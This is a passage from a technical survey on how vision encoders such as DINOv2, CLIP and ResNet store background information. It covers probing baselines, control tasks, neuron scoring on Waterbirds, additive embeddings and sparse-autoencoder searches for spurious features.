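where d is the number of features, k is the number of properties, K limits the size of each feature, and R measures how complicated the properties are for features of that kind. Doubling the number of features halves the limit. The result shows only that a good probe exists, so a researcher may still need many labelled images to find it. For a complicated property, d may also have to be far larger than the few hundred or few thousand entries of a real encoder.

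A probe can therefore score highly whether the probed properties account for most of the representation's variation between images or only a small part of it. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests to tell these cases apart.

The first is reverse prediction. An ordinary probe predicts the properties from the representation, and its forward R² is the share of their variance that it explains. The reverse probe predicts the representation h from the list of properties z:

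R²<sub>rev</sub> = 1 − E‖h − Wz − μ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

Here E is the average over images, and W and μ are the weights and constant that minimize the prediction error. Suppose h has 100 uncorrelated entries with equal variance, and one of them is the scene. The forward R² for the scene is 1, but the reverse R² is 0.01.

A set of r independent properties can explain at most the share of a representation's variance that lies along the r directions in which the representation varies most. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report reverse R² as a fraction of this maximum.

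The second test, spectral concentration, checks whether the properties lie along those leading directions. It rescales the first r directions to equal variance and averages the share of each direction's variance that the properties predict linearly. The third test fits a probe to images in one visual style and evaluates it on the same kind of scene drawn in another style.

The forward score is not enough on its own, because networks with nearly the same forward score can have very different reverse scores. In a simulation, researchers drew pairs of numbers at random, scrambled each pair into 256 wave-like values, and trained small networks to recover the pair through a linear last layer, either with or without a strong penalty on large weights. With 1,024 entries in the representation, both kinds of network reached a forward R² of 1.000, but the reverse R² was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78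 without it. Reading a property from a direction with little variance requires large weights, so the penalty probably pushed the two numbers into the leading directions. An untrained network of the same width also had a forward R² of about 1, but its reverse R² was only about 0.2.

They then tested DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, on computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. The properties were the 12 coordinates that give their positions. The table compares trained encoders with untrained copies, which have the same architecture but random weights:

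| Encoder | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Fraction of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation in new style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, trained | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| DINOv3, untrained | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50, trained | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

For DINOv3, all three new tests separate the trained encoder from its untrained copy more sharply than the forward score does. Training evidently made the positions a larger part of the representation, though still less than a third of the ceiling. For ResNet-50, the untrained copy has the higher forward score and also transfers better to the new style. Kutluozen and colleagues leave this network out of their main counts because its untrained copy keeps normalisation settings that they did not adjust to the images. A linear probe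 on the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, had a forward R² of 0.995, higher than that of any encoder.

The baseline also depends on how the researcher fits the probe. When the penalty on the probe's weights was fixed in advance, the untrained DINOv3 scored 0.33 instead of 0.66, because its features vary much less and the same penalty restrains the probe more. The trained encoder scored 0.88 with the fixed penalty, so training seemed to add 0.55 to the forward score. The difference was only 0.25 when the penalty was chosen separately for each encoder.

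The new tests also have limits. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes on a plain background, reverse R² was 0.09 for DINOv3 and 0.61 for an untrained copy. Position and size account for much of the pixel variation in these images, so a network whose features stay close to the input scores well even untrained. A low score is only weak evidence that a property is unimportant, because a last layer can give a large weight to a direction with little variance.

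These results apply only indirectly to backgrounds, because the experiments mostly probed for object positions, and one further test used facial attributes such as those in CelebA. But the warning about untrained encoders may matter even more for scenes. With the fixed penalty, probes on the untrained DINOv3 located the large people much better than the small animals (average R² of 0.41 against 0.17). A forest or a lake fills most of a photograph, and the two often differ in colour, so an untrained network might well separate them.

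### Control tasks and probe capacity

A flexible probe can also do much of the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with labels that carry no meaning. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word, such as noun or verb, from the representations of a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this task only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

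| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it was much better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity almost fourfold with almost no loss of accuracy. Fitting it to fewer examples also helped on this task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes but did not help consistently. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal, so making a probe linear does not restrain it enough.

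Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with an untrained network that received the same word vectors. A linear probe scored 96.3% on the untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe on ELMo depended less on recognising individual words.

Other researchers have disputed the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives a word like "love" one fixed label, although it can be a noun or a verb, so the task rewards memorising and does not resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By selectivity it would have been the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic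 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that measures both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, presents them as a baseline.

Control experiments on probes need some adaptation for images, because words recur in text but a photograph normally appears only once in a dataset. If a researcher shuffles the scene labels image by image, every probe should score about 50% on new images, however flexible it is. A higher score would reveal a fault, such as duplicate images in the fitting and test sets, but a score of 50% would reveal little about whether the probe can memorise labels. The researcher can get closer to the text version by giving each bird species a random label, "water" or "land", and testing the probe on new images of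 the same species. If the probe scores well, it can recognise species and memorise a label for each, and it might do the same with the real scene labels. Where a dataset reuses background photographs, the researcher can assign random labels to those instead.

### A checklist for background probes

Each of the following checks catches a different error:

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Fit and test the probe on balanced groups | The probe predicts the scene from the bird, or misses a scene that is decodable |
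| Fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the encoder and to raw pixels | The researcher credits training with information that was already easy to read |
| Fit the probe to random labels assigned by species or background photograph | The probe memorises individual items |
| Compare probes of different sizes and penalties | A flexible probe computes the property itself, or a badly chosen penalty hides it |
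| Test the probe on kinds of scene that it has not seen | The probe recognises particular scenes instead of land and water in general |

The background can still be decodable when a probe fails a check. If a scene probe scores 91% on a trained encoder and 88% on its untrained copy, the scene is linearly decodable from both, and the result undermines only the claim that training put the information there. But if the score falls to 50% when the groups are balanced during both fitting and testing, the probe has found no scene information.

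Balanced groups also leave some correlations in place. A probe could separate the oceans and lakes in Waterbirds from the bamboo and broadleaf forests by detecting vertical stems, or camera artifacts that are more common in one set of photographs. To test this, a researcher could fit the probe to ocean and bamboo forest and test it on lake and broadleaf forest, then swap the pairs. This resembles the change of visual style in the tests by Kutluozen and colleagues, but it changes the content of the scene instead. If accuracy drops sharply, the probe may still have found real information about the background, but "ocean versus bamboo" would describe it better than "water versus land".

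## Measurements of where background information sits in the latent code

A probe that passes these checks shows that the background is linearly decodable, but not how the representation stores it. If the background has its own neurons (single entries of the vector), a researcher can delete them, but if it lies along a direction that runs through many neurons, she has to transform the vector first. If the object shares that direction, removing the background also damages information about the object.

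### Scoring single neurons

Darbinyan and colleagues looked for background neurons in three frozen encoders that had not been trained on Waterbirds. Two were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image: a ResNet-50 with 2,048 neurons and a larger network, RegNetY, with 7,392. The third was a DINOv2 vision transformer with 768 neurons.

For each neuron and each training image, they estimated how much every pixel contributed to the neuron's value, using a method called integrated gradients. A separate program outlined the bird. The neuron's score on that image is

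(average size of the contributions from bird pixels) − (average size of the contributions from background pixels),

and its overall score is the mean over the training images. The paper calls this number "spuriousness", although a high value marks a neuron that responds mainly to the bird. A high score also does not mean that the neuron ignores the scene. If the bird fills a fifth of the picture and its pixels contribute 3 units each on average, against 1 unit for background pixels, the score is 2, but the background still contributes more in total.

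Darbinyan and colleagues then kept only the highest-scoring neurons and fitted a linear classifier to the usual Waterbirds training images. With ResNet-50, using the top 100 neurons instead of all 2,048 raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7% and average accuracy from 83.1% to 88.0%.

Any small set of neurons might have helped by giving the classifier fewer ways to use the background. To check this, they applied a random rotation to the vectors and repeated the selection. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so a linear classifier can do equally well on the full vector before and after, but each new neuron is a mixture of the old ones. The best 300 rotated neurons gave only 55.8%, so information about the bird and the background must align to some extent with ResNet-50's original neurons.

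The evidence is weaker for RegNetY. The best 350 neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 83.5% to 88.0%, but 350 rotated neurons achieved almost half of that gain, reaching 85.6%. These figures also vary by one or two points between resampled training sets.

Selecting neurons did not help on DINOv2. The best 100 neurons gave 79.8%, compared with 88.5% for the whole vector, and even 700 of the 768 neurons did no better than the full set. The scores varied less from neuron to neuron than in ResNet-50, and rotation made little difference. Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that each DINOv2 neuron probably mixes background information with other information. In the invented bird vectors used earlier to explain linear probes, the first two entries likewise each depend on both bird and scene, so deleting either one does not help.

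The contrast may come from how the encoders compute their outputs. Just before its final averaging, ResNet-50 sets each neuron's negative values to zero, and Darbinyan and colleagues note that operations applied to each neuron separately favour the original axes. A transformer has no such step immediately before its output. Darbinyan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Splitting the code with a linear autoencoder

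If a linear transformation can separate the bird from the scene, it should be possible to learn one. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder, which maps the representation h to a new code and then reconstructs h from it. The code has a label part h<sub>y</sub>, a background part h<sub>c</sub> and a remainder h<sub>n</sub>. The training minimises

CE(label) + CE + 10 ‖ĥ − h‖ + 50 HSIC(h<sub>y</sub>, h<sub>c</sub>).

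The first two terms are cross-entropy losses for predicting the bird type from h<sub>y</sub> and the scene from h<sub>c</sub>. The third penalises errors in the reconstruction ĥ. The last term, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures statistical dependence between h<sub>y</sub> and h<sub>c</sub> and pushes them to carry separate information. Bird type and scene depend on each other in the original training set, so this term would have penalised h<sub>y</sub> and h<sub>c</sub> for encoding them accurately. To prevent this, the researchers repeated images from the rare groups until all four groups were equally common.

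They then fitted a linear classifier to the label part alone, again on the original training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The neuron rows use 100, 350 and 100 neurons respectively.

| Input to the classifier | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole representation | 60.2 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| Highest-scoring neurons | 67.7 | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| Label part | 78.7 | 87.4 | 93.5 |
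| Label part, 20 principal components | 81.7 | 90.4 | 94.0 |
| Whole representation, balanced backgrounds | 82.9 | 94.1 | 94.6 |

The last row gives a target for comparison, using classifiers fitted to images with equal numbers of land and water scenes. For DINOv2, the label part comes close to this target, so the model's background information can evidently be separated by direction, though not by neuron. For RegNetY, the label part is no better than a good choice of neurons, which suggests that its neurons were already fairly well separated.

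Principal component analysis of the label part raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 78.7% to 81.7%, so the label part must still have contained some background. Darbinyan and colleagues reasoned that the autoencoder has to shrink the background directions, leaving most of the variation along the bird directions. The same analysis of the original representation lowered accuracy to 51.3%, because the background is among the main sources of variation there.

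The autoencoder needs bird-type and scene labels for every training image. Someone with those labels could train a classifier on balanced groups directly, so the method is more useful for studying a representation than for repairing a classifier. Sparse autoencoders search for meaningful directions without such labels.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

DINOv2 differs from the other two encoders in training as well as architecture, because it learned without labels. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) compare architectures more fairly in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*. All their networks were first trained on ImageNet with labels, then on a dataset with a shortcut, either Waterbirds or the skin lesions with coloured patches.

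They also score each neuron, but with a different formula. A method called Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the image regions that drive the neuron, and a threshold turns the map into a highlighted area B<sub>ij</sub> for neuron i and image j. If M<sub>j</sub> is the area of the background or patch, the neuron spurious score is

s<sub>i</sub> = (1/N) Σ<sub>j</sub> |B<sub>ij</sub> ∩ M<sub>j</sub>| / |B<sub>ij</sub>|,

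the average share of the highlighted area that falls on the shortcut. They used 50 training images.

In a ResNet-18 trained on skin lesions, neuron scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons with high scores consistently highlighted the patch and those with low scores the lesion, while those in the middle highlighted the patch in some images and the lesion in others. Disconnecting the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised accuracy on the worst group, malignant lesions with a patch, only from 37% to 40%, so the neurons devoted to the patch account for little of the low accuracy on this group.

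Le and colleagues then refitted the last layer on balanced groups and compared the average scores before and after:

| Network and dataset | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Average neuron score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46 → 82 | 0.45 → 0.42 |
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | 37 → 71 | 0.40 → 0.39 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66 → 86 | 0.14 → 0.14 |
| ViT-B/16, skin lesions | 16 → 76 | 0.23 → 0.26 |

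Refitting set 37% to 89% of the last layer's weights to zero, but the average scores barely changed, so the new layer evidently doesn't select the neurons that respond to the object. It seems to combine neurons so that their background contributions cancel, as subtracting one entry from the other does in the invented bird vectors.

The transformer, ViT-B/16, has lower scores than the ResNet-18, and Le and colleagues found no clear set of background neurons in it. They suggest that its neurons respond to regions spread over the whole image. This could explain the low score for skin lesions, where the patch is small, but not the 0.14 on Waterbirds, where the background usually fills most of the picture and an evenly spread heat map would score well above one half. Empty heat maps count as zero, which may have pulled the average down. The 0.14 is therefore not evidence that the transformer stores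 less about the background.

Le and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, that heat maps show where a neuron responds but not what it responds to. One neuron seemed to track the patch's edge but got a low score because its highlighted area barely overlapped the patch.

The mixing also begins before the last layer. Le and colleagues froze the weights of the ResNet-18 trained on skin lesions and searched for a smaller network inside it, using training data that excluded benign lesions with patches. In this smaller network, the patch made little difference to accuracy within each class. But accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, so some of the discarded connections had helped to recognise malignancy. In the transformer, some attention heads, the components that pass information between image regions, linked the lesion strongly to the patch.

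### What mid-range activations show

Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) shows that this method can hide a shortcut. O'Mahony and colleagues trained a small network to classify white shapes on a black background, in a dataset where squares tended to appear on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The position matched the shape in about 60% of the training images.

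The six images that most strongly activated the "square" output neuron were all large squares, and they were not obviously concentrated on the left. The researchers then sampled six images for which the neuron's value was near zero. Three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. These samples are very small, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers strengthened the link between shape and position.

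The two-cue calculation for birds shows why the middle of the range is informative. If a classifier gives a weight of 3.48 to the bird and 2.94 to the background, a waterbird over water scores about 6.4 and a landbird over land about −6.4. A waterbird over land scores about 0.5 and a landbird over water about −0.5. Both cues agree in the images with the strongest activations, so those images can't show which cue the classifier uses. The images in which the cues conflict score near zero.

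O'Mahony and colleagues turned this into a method for correcting a classifier. They take the images with outputs near zero, discard those whose labels look wrong, and cluster the rest by representation. A person then looks for a cluster that the network should handle better, and they use its images to help refit the last layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.4% to 87.8% without group labels, compared with 90.2% when refitting with group labels on the training data.

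Ambiguous and badly lit images also gather near zero, so the method needs someone to inspect the clusters. The experiments cover output neurons, which have a known meaning. It is still unknown whether mid-range activations are equally revealing for neurons inside the encoder.

### Embeddings as a sum of object and background

Vision-language models such as CLIP may arrange the two kinds of information in a particularly simple way. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested whether the vector for a composite image is close to the sum of the vectors for its object and its background. They scale all vectors to length 1 and compute

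S = cos(v<sub>ab</sub>, v<sub>a</sub> + v<sub>b</sub>),

where v<sub>a</sub> comes from the object, v<sub>b</sub> from the background and v<sub>ab</sub> from the composite. A score of 1 means that the composite points in exactly the same direction as the sum. Over 300,000 composites, SigLIP 2 averaged 0.90 to 0.91, depending on the size of the network, and CLIP 0.79 to 0.82. Networks trained with ImageNet labels scored 0.63 to 0.75 and DINOv2 0.64 to 0.66.

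If the sum were exact, subtracting the background's vector would cancel the background. The first two entries of the invented bird vectors have this structure, with a landbird part of (0, 2), a waterbird part of (2, 0), a forest part of (1, 1) and a lake part of (3, 3):

| Image | Representation | Background part | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird, forest | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
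| Landbird, lake | (3, 5) | (3, 3) | (0, 2) |
| Waterbird, forest | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Waterbird, lake | (5, 3) | (3, 3) | (2, 0) |

After subtraction, the vector depends only on the bird, but the researcher has to know the background part of every image to subtract it. Averaging the vectors for each type of bird avoids this requirement. The mean of the two waterbird vectors is (4, 2), and the mean of the two landbird vectors is (2, 4). Each mean is the bird's own part plus the average background, (2, 2), which is the same for both birds and so can't help tell them apart.

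S can be high without any additive structure, so the scores need some caution. If an encoder's vectors all lie in a narrow cone, so that any two images have a cosine similarity of c, then S is 2c / √(2 + 2c), which is 0.84 when c is 0.8. Zaazou and Thomas note that the vectors of natural images occupy a narrow cone, but S is not corrected for this. Their results for text are more convincing. In one CLIP text encoder, two separate words had an average similarity of 0.61. The formula gives 0.68 for that similarity, but the measured score for word pairs was 0.90.

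A measure that accounts for the common direction gives a different ranking. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, studied computer-drawn scenes with two objects. They estimated each object's contribution to a scene's vector by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contain it, then measured how much of the variance between scenes the sums of these estimates explain (R²). On one set of scenes, R² was 0.75 for CLIP and 0.78 for DINOv2, compared with 0.47 for a network with random weights. DINOv2 was at least as additive as CLIP on all three sets of images they tested.

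The source of the object vectors may explain the disagreement. Uselis and colleagues also edited scene vectors by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's, then used a probe to check whether the result matched the new scene. On one dataset, the probe was right 97% of the time for DINO and 98% for CLIP when the object vectors were averaged over two-object scenes. When they came from images of a single object, accuracy fell to 77% for DINO and 86% for CLIP. Zaazou and Thomas also take their object vectors from separate images, which may make DINOv2 look less additive than it is within a full scene.

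### Pre-training an encoder to ignore the background

Zaazou and Thomas use the averaging idea to train encoders, and call their method background-invariant anchor pre-training. They cut out about 5,000 birds and paste each onto ten random backgrounds. For each bird, they average the vectors a frozen copy of the encoder computes for these images, then scale the average to length 1 to get the bird's anchor. They then train the encoder on the same birds with new random backgrounds, minimising 1 − cos(representation, anchor) to move the representation of every picture of a bird towards that bird's anchor. Finally, they freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier to Waterbirds.

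The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for training sets in which 95% or 100% of the backgrounds match the bird. The control encoder was trained on the same kind of composites with ordinary bird-type labels.

| Encoder | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6 | 24.5 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| Control | 82.7 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 76.8 |
| Anchor pre-training | 92.1 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

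Refitting the last layer on balanced groups does almost as well at 95%, with 91.3% for CLIP, but it requires conflicting images. Anchor pre-training works without conflicting images in the Waterbirds training set, although the random composites used in pre-training include many. Those composites also use the same collections of birds and scenes as Waterbirds, so the benchmark is an easy test of transfer.

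Results on natural photographs are therefore more informative. On two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal, worst-group accuracy was more than ten points higher than with the original encoders. In another test, Zaazou and Thomas pre-trained CLIP on vehicles other than trucks, and its worst-group accuracy at telling cars from trucks rose by 30 points.

It is less clear that additivity is responsible for the gains. With a single background per anchor, nothing averages out, yet worst-group accuracy for CLIP still reached 87.1%. Sixteen backgrounds raised it to 92.1%. Averaging therefore accounts for about five of the roughly 68 points gained over the original encoder with fully matching training data. In a further test, two random vectors at right angles replaced the anchors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Waterbirds accuracy was still 90.2%, but accuracy on the two CounterAnimal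 pairs fell to 11.7% and 7.1%. Most of the background suppression seems to come from forcing many backgrounds onto one target, while the anchors preserve the encoder's other information about birds.

This change makes the pre-trained encoder much worse at recognizing scenes. When CLIP classified scenes by comparing them with text, its accuracy fell from 81% to 1% on oceans and from 93% to zero on classrooms. A trained probe might still recover some of this information, since comparison with text is a weaker test of whether it can be decoded. The change is also easy to undo. When Zaazou and Thomas unfroze the encoder and trained it on the usual Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply.

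### Where a simple sum should fail

Zaazou and Thomas centre each cut-out bird and scale it to between 60% and 80% of the picture, which favours a stable object part. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) describes a method that rewrites an image's CLIP vector as a weighted sum of word vectors, and gives an example of what can happen when an object is off-centre. For a picture with a table and a dog, "dog" had a large weight when the dog was in the centre, but not when it was at the edge. This is a single example, but scene editing experiments by Uselis and colleagues also suggest that position matters. On their most varied scenes, edited DINO vectors retrieved the right scene 48% of the time when each object had one fixed part, and 76% when it had a separate part for each position.

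A sum of separate object and background parts should also fail when the background changes how the encoder represents the object itself. The same grey blur may produce a vector close to a gull's over the sea and close to a pigeon's in a city square, and no fixed blur part could account for both. Achara and colleagues found scene information in the vectors of the bird's own pixels, which is consistent with such interactions. Pasting objects onto random backgrounds is a poor way to look for them, because averaging over unrelated scenes hides any effect that depends on a particular pairing.

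Darbinyan and colleagues showed in 2023 that bird and background share neurons. This entanglement is compatible with additivity, which concerns how the two parts combine. In the table of invented vectors, for example, changing the scene alters both neurons, yet the sum is exact. A linear transformation easily separates the bird and background parts, as the autoencoder did for DINOv2.

The angle between the bird and scene parts matters more than whether they share neurons. In the table, changing the bird moves the vector by (2, −2) and changing the scene moves it by (2, 2). These directions are at right angles, so deleting the scene direction leaves the difference between the birds intact. If changing the bird moved the vector by (2, 0) instead, the vector would still be an exact sum of a bird part and a scene part, but deleting the scene direction would reduce the bird change to (1, −1),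 halving the squared distance between the birds.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that an ideal encoder would represent features linearly and orthogonally. For two binary features such as bird and scene, an encoder is ideal if linear classifiers trained on any three of the four combinations always classify the fourth correctly and give the same probabilities whichever three they were trained on. The vectors for the four combinations must then form a rectangle, in which the bird and scene parts add exactly and changing the bird moves the vector at right angles to changing the scene. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO they found this structure only in part, and encoders that had more of it generalised better to unseen combinations. Even a perfect rectangle would not show that a classifier relies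 on the scene direction, but a researcher can test this by erasing that direction.

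## Searches for background shortcuts without background labels

A scene probe needs scene labels, so a researcher can only probe for backgrounds that someone has already thought of. Probing is easy for Waterbirds, because its makers chose the shortcut. Nobody has a full list of the shortcuts in ImageNet's thousand categories, and few people would guess that networks associate graffiti with freight cars. Several methods therefore search for candidate shortcuts in the network's activations, in the weights of its last layer or in its mistakes.

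### Principal components of each ImageNet class

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all of ImageNet for features that make a network predict a class even when the object is absent. A classifier's last layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, by multiplying every entry of the representation by a weight and adding up the products. Neuhaus and colleagues kept the 2,048 products separate and applied principal component analysis to them, using only the training images of one class. This splits the logit of an image x into

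logit(x) = constant + α<sub>1</sub>(x) + α<sub>2</sub>(x) + …,

where α<sub>l</sub>(x) is what component l adds to the score or takes away from it, compared with the class average. The components often correspond to different subsets of the photographs. For "hummingbird", one of them responded to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training images.

One method for finding suspicious components starts from a plain grey image and slightly changes its pixels to increase one component of the network's representation. If the result looks like a feeder without a bird and the network confidently labels it "hummingbird", the feeder alone may be enough to trigger the label. The test requires an adversarially robust network, one trained to resist small deliberate changes to the pixels, because with an ordinary network the result would look like meaningless noise.

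For each class, a person looked at the ten components whose images received the highest confidence and at the training photographs that activated them most. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues then searched nine million other photographs for pictures that contained a feature but not the object. Four networks, three of them not adversarially trained, labelled pictures of bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". As with the background-only images in ImageNet-9, these errors alone are weak evidence about how the networks classify photographs that do show the object. But the networks also labelled pictures of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class, so the feeder influenced the label more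 than a visible object did.

The Spurious ImageNet dataset contains 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, showing the feature without the class object. A network's score is the probability that it ranks a real photograph of the class above a photograph with only the spurious feature. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. SpuFix, a correction tested in the same work, removes the positive contributions of the spurious components from the class's logit. Suppose a photograph of a bee on a feeder gets a logit of 8 for "hummingbird", 3 of it from the feeder component, and 6 for "bee". Removing the 3 lowers "hummingbird" to 5, so the answer changes to "bee".

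| Network | Training images | Original score | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | A larger version of ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 |

SpuFix lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points for the robust network and by at most 0.1 points for the other networks. It also helped the other networks much less, perhaps because the components came from the robust network and had to be matched to directions in each of the others.

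The low scores partly reflect how Neuhaus and colleagues chose the photographs. They kept a photograph only if at least two of four networks, including the robust ResNet-50, mislabeled it. As with CounterAnimal, the networks that weren't used in the selection give a fairer measure.

It is hard to know how many shortcuts such a search misses. An earlier search, which produced the Salient ImageNet dataset, examined the five most important neurons for each class and listed 630 spurious features under looser criteria, but it still missed feeders as a shortcut for hummingbirds, leaves for koalas and graffiti for freight cars.

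### Sparse autoencoders

Principal component analysis can find no more directions than the representation has entries, and it forces them to be at right angles. A sparse autoencoder has neither restriction. It rewrites a vector z as a sum of a few directions from a much longer learned list, often 16 or 32 times as long as z. An encoder computes one coefficient per direction, f = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub> z), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as ẑ = W<sub>dec</sub> f. Training minimises

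‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ f<sub>i</sub>,

where the second term pushes most coefficients to zero. Researchers call each direction, together with its coefficient, a feature. They hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing, such as sand.

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, use a sparse autoencoder to look for biases in datasets. They trained it on the patch vectors that a CLIP model computes for ImageNet photographs. For each class, they then sort the features into "target" concepts, which are needed to recognise the class, and "context" concepts, which are not. The sorting relies on two ratios based on how well CLIP matches an image to the class name:

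- necessity: the match for the whole image divided by the match with the concept's region hidden
- sufficiency: the match with only that region visible divided by the match for the whole image

Suppose a photograph of a sea turtle matches the name "sea turtle" with a score of 0.30. The score is 0.20 with the shell hidden and 0.27 with only the shell visible. Dividing the original score by the first gives 1.5, and dividing the second by the original gives 0.9, for an average of 1.2. If the score is 0.29 with the sand hidden and 0.18 with only the sand visible, the same calculation gives about 0.8. Concepts whose average is well above the others for that class are targets, and the rest are context. A context concept counts as a bias if its mean activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for all context concepts.

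ConceptScope found that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle photographs show a beach and only 15% an underwater scene. It also found links between mannequins and necklaces, and between ice rinks and New York City in a collection of scene photographs. On Waterbirds, where the bias is known, all ten test images it retrieved for each candidate bias contained the right background, but two earlier methods did as well. A harder benchmark, NICO++, links each class to its own context. When that link was strongest, 74% of the retrieved images were right, compared with 65% for the best earlier method.

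The sorting has two weaknesses. It uses CLIP to identify which concepts are necessary, so if CLIP relies on water to recognise a waterbird, the sorting may classify water as a target and exclude it from the search. The test for bias also compares a concept only with other concepts in the same class, so a blurred green background that is common in every class could count as a bias, although it would not help a classifier tell the classes apart.

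ConceptScope finds biases in a dataset, but a classifier trained on that dataset may not use them. To test whether classifiers do, Choi and Lim grouped ImageNet's test images by how strongly they showed the target and bias concepts of their class. The 34 networks they tested were most accurate when both were strong, and less accurate when the target was strong but the bias was weak. This is consistent with the networks using the context, but the groups of photographs may also differ in difficulty, as with CounterAnimal.

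### How reliable the features are

A feature helps in a search only if a person can tell what it responds to. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether features meet this condition in 27 combinations of sparse autoencoder, image encoder and dataset. A language model read captions of image patches along with a feature's activations and guessed what the feature responded to. It then used that guess to predict the feature's activations for other images, again from captions. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

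The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although every autoencoder's reconstructions explained at least 89% of the variance in the encoder's vectors. The score did not correlate strongly with standard quality measures, such as how few features are active at once, or with a separate measure designed to test whether each feature has a single meaning. A researcher therefore can't choose a readable autoencoder by its reconstruction error or sparsity. Some of the scores may be low because a short caption of a patch leaves out much of the information available to the encoder.

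Scenes may be easier to recognise than most concepts. In a survey of 16 people, most correctly identified one feature as "water" and another as "branches". Their predictions of the activations correlated with the actual values at an average of 0.63 for water and 0.51 for branches, compared with 0.88 and 0.66 for the language model's predictions. Two features are too few to establish this for backgrounds in general.

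Features also depend on the random numbers with which training starts. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five sparse autoencoders on the same layer of an encoder, each from a different random start, and paired each feature in one with the feature in another whose direction was most similar, using each feature only once. He or she then removed a feature from the layer, separately removed its partner, and compared the changes δ<sub>1</sub> and δ<sub>2</sub> in the encoder's final output. A pair passed if

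Σ‖δ<sub>2</sub> − δ<sub>1</sub>‖² / Σ‖δ<sub>1</sub>‖² ≤ 0.25,

where the sums run over a set of new images. A partner that has exactly half the effect in the same direction just passes.

Across three settings with DINOv2 and SigLIP encoders, 12% to 70% of the pairs passed. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions or when Li shuffled the partners. So many features reflect something real in the encoder, but in the worst setting seven in eight had no partner with the same effect. These autoencoders learned from only 4,000 photographs, and ones trained on all of ImageNet may be more stable.

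Choi and Lim repeated their bias search with four autoencoders trained from different random starts, and its precision had a standard deviation of less than two percentage points. The search can be this stable even if the autoencoders learn different features, because a search for beach scenes only needs each autoencoder to have some feature for beaches. Deleting a single "beach" feature to test or repair a classifier is riskier, because deleting its counterpart in another autoencoder may have a different effect.

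### A gradient step on misclassified images

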